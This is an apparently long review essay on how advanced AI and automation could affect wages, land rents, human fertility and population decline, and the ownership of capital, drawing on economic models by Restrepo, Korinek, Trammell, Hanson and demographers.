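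Once A and C stabilise, the wage stops growing. If each of 100 workers would take 10 units of computing power to replace, and machines supply another 1,000 units, the workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 100,000 units instead, the workers receive about 1 per cent. As machines supply more computing power, the labour share tends to zero, although each worker earns as much as before.

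Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. He imagines sending 1 per cent of them to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. If they produced more there than they earned outside, the economy could raise its output by sending them, which contradicts the assumption that it was already efficient. But he warns that the proof fails if the machines use a finite resource that the workers also need. People in the zone would need land, and would have to outbid the machines for it unless they already owned it.

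Restrepo's figures also suggest that the limit on wages could be very high for some time. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers, the latter based on a 2023 source. On those numbers, the computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. While computing power is so scarce, replacing a worker is expensive. Restrepo finds that total wages never fall during the transition if computing power is what limits automation. If technical knowledge is what limits it, pay can drop suddenly in one occupation after another, while people in the last jobs to be automated briefly earn far more than their long-run wage.

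Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) studies this transition in more detail, ranking tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As in Edhan and Hellman's model, automating a task raises the value of the remaining human work but crowds people into less of it. In one example, the economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. Labour is an eleventh of the total input in this economy, so once less than an eleventh of tasks are left to people, there are too many people for the work.

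Whether wages can rise forever depends on a race between automation and the building of machines. Let r be the yearly rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, g the growth rate that the economy would approach as automation neared completion, and σ the ease with which more of one task makes up for less of another, which is below one. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, long-run wage growth is

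r/(1 − σ) when r is at most (1 − σ)g

(g − r)/σ when r is between (1 − σ)g and g

and zero when r is above g. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, g is 18 per cent and σ is 0.5. If human-only tasks shrink by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent, much as they have over the past century. If the tasks shrink by 12 per cent a year, wages grow by 12 per cent. If they shrink by 20 per cent, machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build equipment for the people who remain, and wages fall to what an equal amount of machinery earns. Wages also end up there if machines can eventually do everything, however much people save.

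How low wages would fall remains an open question. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the review of growth models, argues that Korinek and Suh's method cannot settle it. They hold one parameter constant while changing another, and an equally reasonable choice would produce a different wage. Their simulations show how wages could collapse, but the size of the collapse is not evidence of how far wages would fall.

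Trammell also explains why a cheap replacement need not mean a low wage. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do an hour of human work, the kilowatt-hour may simply become as valuable as the work. A robot that can do everything a person can is like an extra person, and a larger population doesn't make a country poorer as long as its equipment keeps pace. In one of his examples, machines can produce everything without people, but people still add a little that machines don't:

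Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

AK is the amount of machinery and BL the amount of labour, each adjusted for its productivity. With 100 units of machinery and one of labour, output is 121 and the wage is 11, or 9 per cent of output. With 10,000 units of machinery, the wage rises to 101 but is only 1 per cent of output. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, and doubling both doubles output, the wage stays the same as machines multiply. The wage reliably falls only if machines are perfect or near-perfect substitutes for people and doubling both less than doubles output because something else is in short supply.

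In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can fully replace earn a wage tied to the price of AI during the transition, while workers still needed for automated production earn wages that rise with total output.

### Comparative advantage and horses

Economists often reply to fears about automation with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a woman can make 100 chairs or give 1,000 haircuts in a year. A machine is faster at both, and uses 2 units of energy for a chair and half a unit for a haircut. In the time she takes to give a haircut, she could make a tenth of a chair, while the energy the machine uses for a haircut could make a quarter of a chair, so she has a comparative advantage in haircuts. A year of her haircuts saves 500 units of energy, enough for the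 machine to make 250 chairs. If the machine's owner pays her close to that many chairs, she ends up with far more than the 100 she could have made herself, and the owner gains a little too.

Her wage still isn't enough to live on if she needs 800 units of energy a year. Comparative advantage guarantees that she is better off trading than not trading, but either way she may not have enough to live on. Her wage can also fall without her losing her comparative advantage. If a better machine can cut hair with 0.3 units of energy, haircuts are still her best line of work, but a year of them is now worth only 300 units.

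*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that even very capable AIs can't be in two places at once, so they will leave some work to people, just as skilled workers leave some to the unskilled. That is a good reason to expect jobs, but it doesn't establish what they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that nothing in economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level, and points out that there are far fewer horses now than before the car. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but it made no financial sense to keep a horse once its work was worth less than its hay and stabling.

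Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new tasks for people have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. This is good evidence about machines that could do only some kinds of work, but not about machines that could learn any new task as soon as it appeared. Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can vote and own land, so a person whose work is worth less than her food could still live on rent from land she owns.

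Comparative advantage also doesn't reserve any particular job for people. Restrepo notes that when a large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their prices, while only the small one specialises. Machines would be like the large country and do every kind of bottleneck work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly finds that, within a single job, it can be cheaper to give a step to AI no matter how much better a person is at it, depending on who does the steps before and after.

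### Two populations on the same land

Land and energy might supply the shortage that Trammell's analysis requires. Korinek built his model of people and machines as two populations for this question. Each population grows or shrinks according to how much its members absorb. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works through a simple case. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps pulling incomes back to subsistence. Output is

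Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where T is the fixed resource, α is its share of income, and the bracket adds up the work of people and machines. They are perfect substitutes, and doubling both without more land less than doubles output.

In this example, an economy has 100 units of land, land receives half of all income, and each person and each machine needs one unit of output to keep going. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four. The economy can then sustain the following combinations of people and machines, which are points on Korinek's absorption frontier.

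| Machines | People | Total output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 67 | 133 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 54 | 354 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 | none |

The first machine adds about two units of output and uses one, so it leaves enough for one more person. As more machines work the same land, each one adds less. The sixty-seventh adds only about as much as it uses, and every machine after that uses more than it adds, which leaves less for people. With 200 machines, the economy produces three times as much as it did with none but supports no more people than it did then.

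Less capable machines would have been no help to people at all. Korinek's condition for machines to increase the number of people an economy can support is

(1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

where sₘ and sₕ are what a machine and a person need for subsistence. When land receives half of income, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a person for each unit of upkeep. If it did only the same amount, each machine would take the place of one person.

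The wage column is more worrying than the population column. Even at the best point for people, with 133 of them alive, a person's wage covers only a quarter of what it takes to live. Rent from land covers the rest. People reach that point only if they receive all the rent and the machines keep just enough to run on. Korinek remarks that the machines could even have their freedom, as long as they had no money. If machines could own land, or their designers let them keep more than they need to run, the economy would move down the table.

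In a more general version, Korinek shows that human numbers and the value of human work both shrink towards zero as machines improve, unless people keep all the rent, machines have no use for the resources that people live on, or machines depend on something that only people can make. Samuel Butler's hopes rested on this last condition, which a self-sufficient machine population by definition would not meet.

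Korinek and Suh's hopeful scenario also fails when a fixed resource is added. If the resource accounts for 10 per cent of income and human-only tasks shrink by just 1 per cent a year, wages peak after about 10 years, and workers lose their scarcity value after about 25. The fixed resource reduces the return on additional machines, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation, even though some tasks always remain for people.

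### A machine population that doubles in months

In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how quickly this might happen. At first, computers are expensive and do only a few jobs. They complement workers, and wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they become worth using as substitutes for people, and from then on a worker can earn no more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages in Hanson's model, and a $40,000 salary would fall to $1,250 within a decade.

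In Hanson's main example, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The machine population grows even faster, at roughly the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall. This is about 80 per cent a year, or a doubling about every ten months. Income per machine therefore keeps falling, as in Malthus. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a human needs if machines need less. But people who owned a constant fraction of the capital would see their incomes grow with the economy, about 90-fold in ten years before allowing for population growth.

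The fall in wages requires interest rates to stay fairly steady. Hanson also assumes that doubling labour and every kind of capital together raises output by only about 70 per cent. Trammell points out that doubling them should come close to doubling output for now, because natural resources still receive so little of total income. Hanson cited his earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. This has not happened, although he had stressed that the date was uncertain.

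### Waste heat and the room in space

A machine economy on Earth would eventually have trouble getting rid of its heat. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman calls this the hardest physical limit to engineer around.

He gives round figures of 10¹³ watts for the world's present energy use and 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of that sunlight and absorbs the remaining 1.4 × 10¹⁷ watts. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 140 times present energy use. Waste heat would reach that level after just over seven doublings of energy use, or about six if present use is nearer to 2 × 10¹³ watts.

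Energy use at the 1 per cent mark would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C before clouds, ice and water vapour responded, and three further doublings would bring the warming to about 5°C. If energy use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's fastest estimate, it would reach 1 per cent in about seven years, compared with 250 years at 2 per cent annual growth.

The calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors, fuel, or solar stations in space that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they take up land, so a machine economy that used them to avoid overheating the planet would compete more directly with farms for land.

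Shulman expects these pressures to move industry off the planet. There is little reason to keep computer chips on Earth, and their owners could run them in orbit and send back the results, such as designs for drugs. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does. That is room for another 31 doublings, which an economy that doubled every year would use up in about three decades.

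If building in space cost machine owners less than outbidding farmers, the main benefit for people on Earth would be cheaper land. This would come close to Korinek's exception for machines that have no use for the resources people live on. Wages would benefit less, because abundant energy in orbit would make it cheaper to replace anyone whose work could be done there and sent to Earth by radio.

### Cheap goods and dear land

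Whether a wage is enough to live on depends on what it has to buy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses the production function

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where L is labour, including AIs that do human work, K is other capital, W is land, and a, b and c add up to one. Suppose that land's share, c, is 0.05, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land. Output grows about 700-fold. The wage, measured in goods generally, falls by 29 per cent, and technical progress of 1 per cent a year would make up for that in 35 years. On this measure the danger looks small.

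Land still receives a twentieth of an income that is now 700 times larger, so the rent on each hectare is 700 times higher. Relative to that rent, the wage has fallen by a factor of 1,000. If the land that grew a worker's food used to cost 1 per cent of her wage, it now costs ten times her wage. General technical progress doesn't make land more affordable for her, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so she could buy more manufactured goods, such as chairs, but less food.

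Her survival would then depend on whether food production could use much less land. Machines might grow food in stacked trays under lamps or make it in tanks, but they could not reduce the energy a body uses. Shulman puts that energy at 100 watts, or nearly 900 kilowatt-hours a year, of which the brain uses 20 watts. A computer as efficient as a brain could do 2,000 hours of thinking with 40 kilowatt-hours. No such computer exists, and physical work would take more energy, but the comparison suggests that a gap between 500 and 800 units is a cautious example.

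In an economy without such machines, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labour shortage pushes wages back up. Epoch AI's essay argues that AI removes this floor, since machines can replace the workers who die and may need fewer resources than people do. Its author guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

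Land can hardly explain the earlier date, because so little of total income now goes to it. The essay's short-run argument is that AIs may multiply much faster than railways, factories and other equipment, leaving each worker with less equipment. According to the essay, AI should also speed up technical progress, which may well outweigh this shortage. Trammell describes another danger that does not depend on land. If investment in fully automated production becomes very profitable, owners may stop buying the tools that make people productive, and wages can then fall towards zero even though doubling all inputs would still double output. To prevent this, tools for people would have to improve almost as quickly as robots.

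Land may become expensive even if machines don't want it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that rents on fixed goods depend on how much people spend on automated goods, and that the price of automated goods alone is not enough to predict those rents. Suppose a household earns 100, spends 60 on manufactured goods and has 40 left for housing. If the price of goods halves and the household buys the same amount, it has 70 left, but so do its neighbours, who are bidding for the same houses. If each household instead buys three times as much, it spends 90 and has only 10 left for housing. Cheaper goods can therefore raise or lower the price of land.

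In this scenario, people would go hungry because they could not afford food, even though the economy could feed them many thousands of times over. Shulman calculates that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would provide at least a million watts per person. A human body needs a ten-thousandth of that.

### Where the missing 300 might come from

If buyers value human work because a human does it, the cost of a machine no longer limits the wage. Hanson considers a case in which people want to be served by a real person, perhaps for status, and such work keeps 5 per cent of total income. Wages then rise with output, which still doubles every 27 months. The argument about land would also fail, because wages and rents would each be a steady share of the same growing income. Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could have a similar effect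 if societies chose to keep enough of them for people.

Restrepo thinks buyers would eventually stop preferring humans. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless machine that matched the best therapists and knew the patient perfectly. If enough computing power can make up for the human touch, the cost of that computing power still limits the wage, though the limit may be high. Shulman similarly argues that a robot nanny could be available all night, know more about children than any person and never lose its temper. He adds that among people with equal incomes, buying an hour of someone's time means working about an hour to pay for it, which few would do for a worse service. Very rich owners would not face this trade-off, so demand for human servants might last longest in a very unequal society, where it could support some people but is unlikely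 to support everyone.

Rent is a more dependable answer for people who receive it. Machines that make land expensive for tenants also make its owners rich, and a farmer who owns enough land to feed her family doesn't have to care what machines would pay for it. In the example, owning a plot that machines would rent for 300 units a year closes the gap. None of this helps people without land, and it helps owners only while their property rights last.

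Financial savings could also support a person, and she would need less of them in a fast-growing economy, where returns would be higher. To receive 300 units a year, she needs savings of 6,000 units at a return of 5 per cent, but only 600 at 50 per cent. She would have to reinvest part of the return, though, because land and energy would keep getting more expensive. Trammell expects most people eventually to live on investments, even if they start with little, or on redistribution. To live on investments, they would need something to invest before their wages fall.

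People would have longer to save if machines multiplied slowly. Shulman considers factories that make 10 million advanced AI chips a year, each with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that rate, it would take about 800 years to match the brains of everyone alive. If production doubled every year, it would take less than ten. In Zaccone and colleagues' middle scenarios, the number of robots grows by 4 per cent a year. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would take well over a century to reach the 1 per cent heat mark, so a worker and her children could all save throughout their careers.

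## Human population decline

If people could no longer afford to live, hunger would reduce their numbers. But the human population may shrink without such a disaster, because in most countries people now have too few children to replace themselves, and birth rates were falling long before AI could have affected them. A smaller population would not necessarily be less important, because the number of people, their share of all the agents in the world, and their power over what happens can each fall while the other two hold steady.

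Human numbers, humans' share of all agents, and human power can each fall without the other two. The Black Death killed roughly a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but humans' share of agents did not fall, and the surviving labourers could demand better pay because there were fewer of them. If ten billion people bought thirty billion obedient household robots, humans would go from being all of the agents to a quarter of them, though nobody would have died and the robots would still follow people's orders. Humans could lose power while their numbers and share stayed almost the same if ten billion people let a handful of AI systems run the courts, the army and the tax office and then could not take these back. Share is the vaguest of the three measures, because it is unclear whether a program running in a million copies is one agent or a million.

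The rest of this section is mostly about numbers, for which there are good data and a long research literature.

### The official projection

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years before. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026), but in October the Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest.

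This central projection largely extends historical trends. It assumes that birth rates will keep falling where they are high and recover a little where they are now lowest, and it makes no allowance for advanced AI. The UN also publishes scenarios that change one assumption at a time. In the low-fertility scenario, women have on average half a child fewer than in the central projection (Nater, 2024, *UN population scenarios*). The population then peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie. That is more than three billion fewer people in 2100 than in the central projection. The scenario is hypothetical and has no probability assigned to it.

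Recent births have been closer to the low scenario than the UN expected. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* puts worldwide fertility at 3.3 births per woman in 1990, and Wood Mackenzie puts it at 2.2 in 2025. China's population fell by 3.4 million that year and is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. The error is less than 1 per cent, but it arose within two years.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's population projections are much too high. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility for the first time. (The worldwide replacement level is slightly above 2.1 children per woman because more girls die young in poor countries.) They project that the population will peak at nine billion in 2056, according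 to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. The population would keep growing for thirty years after fertility fell below replacement because the large generations already born have yet to reach childbearing age.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a worldwide trend from each country's own. They found that 219 of the national trends were falling and none were levelling off. The decline is now concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, Pielke (2025) cites Fernández-Villaverde's figures of 1.06 births per woman in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey, all lower than in the United States.

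The two economists admit that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and they point out that small changes in behaviour can greatly change the average because women can only have whole numbers of children. Suppose that among ten women, two have three children, five have two, two have one and one has none, for a total of 18 children, or 1.8 each. If five of the women each had one child fewer, the average would be 1.3.

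### What low fertility adds up to

If women have F births each and replacement takes 2.1, each generation is F/2.1 times the size of the last. After k generations a population that started at N₀ has become

N = N₀(F/2.1)ᵏ

At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. A population of ten billion would fall to about 350 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries.

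| Births per woman | Each generation relative to the last | Ten billion after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.8 | 86% | 4.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1.9 billion | 350 million |
| 1.2 | 57% | 610 million | 37 million |

The formula ignores the population's age structure and any change in life expectancy. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) accounts for both by projecting each country and age group separately. It follows the UN's central projection to 2100, then assumes that every country gradually moves towards the same fertility rate while life expectancy rises to 100. If the world settled at 1.2 births per woman, the rate in East Asia today, the population would be one billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. Annual births would fall from 135 million in 2022 to about 10 million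 by 2280.

About 120 billion people have been born so far. In some of Spears and colleagues' low-fertility scenarios, only 26 billion more would ever be born, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. They stress that they are working out the consequences of low fertility, not predicting it. The outcome is extremely sensitive to the assumed fertility rate. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculated in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* that a worldwide rate of 1.5 children per woman would leave 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200, while a rate of 2.5 would produce 33 to 37 billion.

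Nobody has good grounds for assuming a particular birth rate for the next three hundred years. But a population will keep shrinking at any steady fertility rate below replacement, even if the rate stops falling, as Geruso and Spears emphasise in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026). They also examine how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, which is a better guide than the births of a single year. Wherever this number has fallen low, it has not recovered. Policies to encourage births can raise the annual figures considerably while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives, since some parents just have the same children sooner. Spears and colleagues also cite an estimate by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková of a 90 per cent chance that worldwide fertility will be below replacement in 2250.

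The human population could decline for a long time before it became small by historical standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation* notes that East Asia, probably the worst-affected region, should still have 50 per cent more people in 2100 than it had in 1920, when Westerners were alarmed by how many East Asians there were.

### Ideas and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has given the best-known economic reason to worry about a shrinking population. In the growth theory he works with, living standards rise because people discover ideas that everyone can then use, and a smaller population discovers fewer of them. If a population of ten billion fell by 1 per cent a year for ever, people would live only a trillion more person-years in total, a hundred times the starting population. They would therefore discover only a finite number of new ideas.

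Let g be the present growth rate of useful knowledge, η the rate at which the population shrinks, and β a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Knowledge then levels off at

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times its present amount. If knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, knowledge ends up about 59 per cent greater than today and stops there, while the population dwindles towards nothing. With a constant population it would have grown without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones also found that a society which waits too long before raising its birth rate can get stuck on the declining path, even if it chooses the best policy from then on.

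This argument would fail if machines could do research. Even a fixed number of AI researchers would supply unlimited researcher-years if somebody kept them running indefinitely. But they would have to manage every essential step, or the number of human researchers would still limit progress.

Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that low fertility could prevent most future people from ever existing, even without a catastrophe. Those who think humanity's main task is to safeguard the enormous number of people who could live in the future usually worry about sudden catastrophes instead. Geruso and Spears also argue that a catastrophe could more easily wipe out a small population, though this depends on how small it is. The 350 million people of the example are about as many as were alive in the fourteenth century, when the species survived the plague. At 1.5 births per woman,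 the population would take more than eight hundred years to fall from ten billion to one million. A self-sufficient machine population might make a population that small safer, since people would not have to staff their own power stations, but only for as long as the machines went on serving them.

### Would large families take over?

One reply is that people who want many children will have them, and their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else. Suppose that 95 per cent of a population has 1.5 births per woman and 5 per cent has 3. If all children keep their parents' birth rate, the population shrinks to 46 per cent of its original size after four generations. By then the large families make up nearly half of it, and in the ninth generation the population exceeds its original size.

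*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes models by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility can last only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families. In these models, if children reliably adopt their parents' preferences, those who prefer large families eventually dominate, even if 80 per cent of people initially preferred small ones. The economist Vogl found that as fertility approaches replacement level, the link between parents' and children's family sizes strengthens and pushes average family size back up.

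The outcome depends on how reliably children inherit high fertility. In the example, if 30 per cent of children from large families adopt the habits of the majority, the large-family group only replaces itself, because 70 per cent of 3 is 2.1. If more leave, it shrinks too. *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* (2022) makes this objection and adds that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest. The measured link between the family sizes of parents and children is also weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that each additional sibling is associated with about 4 per cent higher fertility. A woman with four more siblings than her neighbour would be expected to have about 17 per cent more children, or 1.76 where the neighbour has 1.5. *Is the Family Size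 of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link has weakened in France among people born since the mid-1950s.

National averages could hide a few small, closed communities that keep nearly all their children. Such a community would probably come to make up most of the population if it kept both its high birth rate and its members for ten generations. But few groups have been tested for that long, and none has been tested alongside machines that could offer its children an easy life elsewhere.

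### How machines might change the number of births

The history of fertility gives little support to the idea that machines could lower births by taking away people's incomes, even though raising a child is expensive. Poor people have usually had more children than rich ones. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income and prices can't account for the decline in fertility, and attributes it to "shifting priorities", with parenthood mattering less in adult life. A permanent loss of work would differ from a short-term fall in income. It would also take away status, and people who see no secure place for themselves may never settle down with anyone. However, if paid work now competes with parenthood, its disappearance might raise births.

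Artificial companions could reduce births by making it easier to live without a human partner, even if they appealed to only some people. If a fifth of the women who would have become mothers had no children as a result, and the rest had as many as before, fertility would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 children per woman. After ten generations, the population would be 37 million instead of 350 million. Removing the companions would not raise fertility to replacement level, though. In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears (2025) found that in many populations even mothers average too few children to replace themselves.

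Children have also been a form of insurance. People who expect a machine to nurse them, or who have no farm or business that needs an heir, have one less reason to have a child. Pensions and nursing homes have already removed much of this motive in rich countries, so robots would probably make a bigger difference in poorer ones.

Machines could also raise birth rates. People without jobs would have more time for children, and those who own part of a fast-growing machine economy could afford bigger homes and more help. If each generation is 71 per cent as large as the last, dividing the same estate equally gives each heir about 40 per cent more than if the generations were the same size. Robots that could be trusted to look after a baby at night might persuade some couples to have another child.

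Medicine might let women have children at fifty or sixty. Some would have more children and others would have the same number later, both of which slow the decline. At 1.5 births per woman, the population falls by about 1.1 per cent a year if mothers are 30 on average and 0.75 per cent if they are 45. Longer lives add people once, because the old stay around, but each generation is still smaller than the one before. Spears and colleagues got very similar results when they raised life expectancy from 100 to 120. Longer life would stop the decline only if hardly anyone died.

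Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, put some of these forces into one model. It has two generations, workers and retirees. Workers decide how much to save and how many children to have, and each child takes a fraction κ of their time. Firms use labour, ordinary capital and "AI capital", which replaces people in some tasks but makes labour as a whole more productive. With logarithmic preferences, a standard simplification, the workers' best choice for the number of children comes out as

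n = (1 + d/w) / [κ(2 + βγ)]

where w is the wage, d is dividends, β is the weight people give to the future and γ is their chance of living to retirement. If wages and dividends rise in step, births stay the same, because a richer family can afford more children but gives up more pay for each hour spent with them. If dividends go from a tenth of the wage to half of it while nothing else changes, births rise by 36 per cent. A higher chance of reaching old age lowers births, since people save more for retirement.

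Yango then let wages, dividends and interest rates respond to an improvement in AI technology and to an increase in longevity. Better AI raised births modestly by raising incomes, while greater longevity lowered them. The model also produces an almost perfect negative correlation between births and hours worked, but this is nearly built in, because the model treats time not spent on children as time spent at work.

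The positive effect of AI on births held up when Yango varied several assumptions. This effect and the effect on wages reversed only when AI could replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from economies in which machines still need people. An economy run by self-sufficient machines would be much closer to the case Yango treats as implausible, so the paper's main result can't be assumed to hold there. In the model, the improvement in AI is also temporary, and working-age households own the firms, so anyone who loses wages also receives dividends.

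Children in this model also don't need food or land. They require only time, so a robot nanny that halved κ would double the number of births. Few parents would respond so strongly, partly because many have children to spend time with them. The model also treats the desire for children as fixed, so it ignores the effects of changed priorities or artificial companions. It shows that AI need not lower births, but it can't be used to predict what would happen in a world where machines do everything. The other arguments in either direction are even more speculative.

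### The forecast of 100 million

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, has made a much more definite forecast. He expects AI to help reduce the world's population to 100 million by 2300, according to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025). He made the forecast in an interview with the British tabloid The Sun, according to Yardbarker's *Tech Professor Issues Stark Warning*. Kak thinks robots will replace most jobs and even relationships, and that people will stop having children. He does not expect robots to become conscious or attack anyone. He cites the shrinking populations of Europe, China, Japan and South Korea as evidence. His book *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses population collapse at length, according to a review in India Currents, but the press coverage presents the number as his judgement and offers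 no demographic model for it.

Kak's figure of 100 million people in 2300 is conceivable. To fall that far from a peak of nine billion in 2056, the world would need about 1.2 births per woman for the whole period. Spears and colleagues also modelled a rate of 1.2, but the world approached it only after 2100 in their projection, and there were still a billion people in 2340. Kak's date therefore requires fertility worldwide to fall to East Asian levels within a few decades and stay there.

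That calculation does not involve AI. The declines Kak cites began before AI had replaced many workers, so they show that fertility can fall very low without it, but not that AI will push fertility lower or keep it low. Low fertility could lead to the outcome he forecasts, but nobody has yet shown that AI causes low fertility.

### Shrinking without a penalty

Governments have practical reasons to want more births. *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) mentions China's new "birth support" measures and a Russian law against "child-free propaganda", both from 2024. One worry behind such policies is that there will be too few workers to support the old. In 2019 Japan had about one person over 65 for every two of working age, the highest ratio of any country. According to Spears and colleagues, if the world settled at 1.2 births per woman and people still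 retired at 65, there would eventually be three people over 65 for every two of working age.

That would be very hard to sustain with human labour, but it might hardly matter if machines could farm, build and nurse. Automation already tends to spread where workers are scarce, and Yango cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo showing that the countries with the most old people per worker also have the most robots per worker. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to encourage investment in AI. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, is more cautious, saying automation could make up for part of the shortage.

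Low birth rates encourage automation, which in turn makes low birth rates easier to live with. If machines also did the research, Jones's penalty would disappear. If a country's factories, hospitals and laboratories ran without human workers, its government would lose its main economic reason to want more people.

This might change little in practice, since policies to raise births have achieved little. A machine economy could also pay for far more generous policies, such as a full salary for every parent, but someone would need a reason to spend the money other than a shortage of workers. People might want children for their own sake, or want their language or religion to survive. Those motives are as strong in a rich society as in a struggling one, but so far they haven't been enough to keep fertility at replacement level.

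Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". A severe shortage of workers might have pushed governments to try drastic measures, but machines would remove that pressure. Timing matters because a return to replacement fertility stops the decline without reversing it. Spears and colleagues calculate that the world's population would settle at about eight billion if it began to return to replacement fertility in 2125, but at between two and four billion if it began in 2175.

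## Who owns and governs a machine economy

A shrinking population could still be rich. If people owned the machines, or the land that machines need, they could live on the income without working, and fewer heirs would have to share it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) describes and disputes the hope that humanity could live this way, as a rentier class that adds little to production but collects most of the proceeds because it owns the machines. Ownership would probably still matter in a world of great plenty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that prices will exist as long as many parties trade with one another, and that abundance has limits however fast the economy grows.

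Most people can live this way only if they own something to begin with, they keep it, and the law continues to protect it.

### Who owns the machines now

Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. They put it at 0.75 for American wealth as a whole and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

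The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City is not used to make chips or robots, and the very rich are unlikely to want it, so Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to its value until machines need the land. They expect the largest gains to go to young companies built around AI. Small investors can rarely buy into such companies before they reach the stock market, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

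Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. Natural resources would not make up for this soon, because they still earn a small share of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

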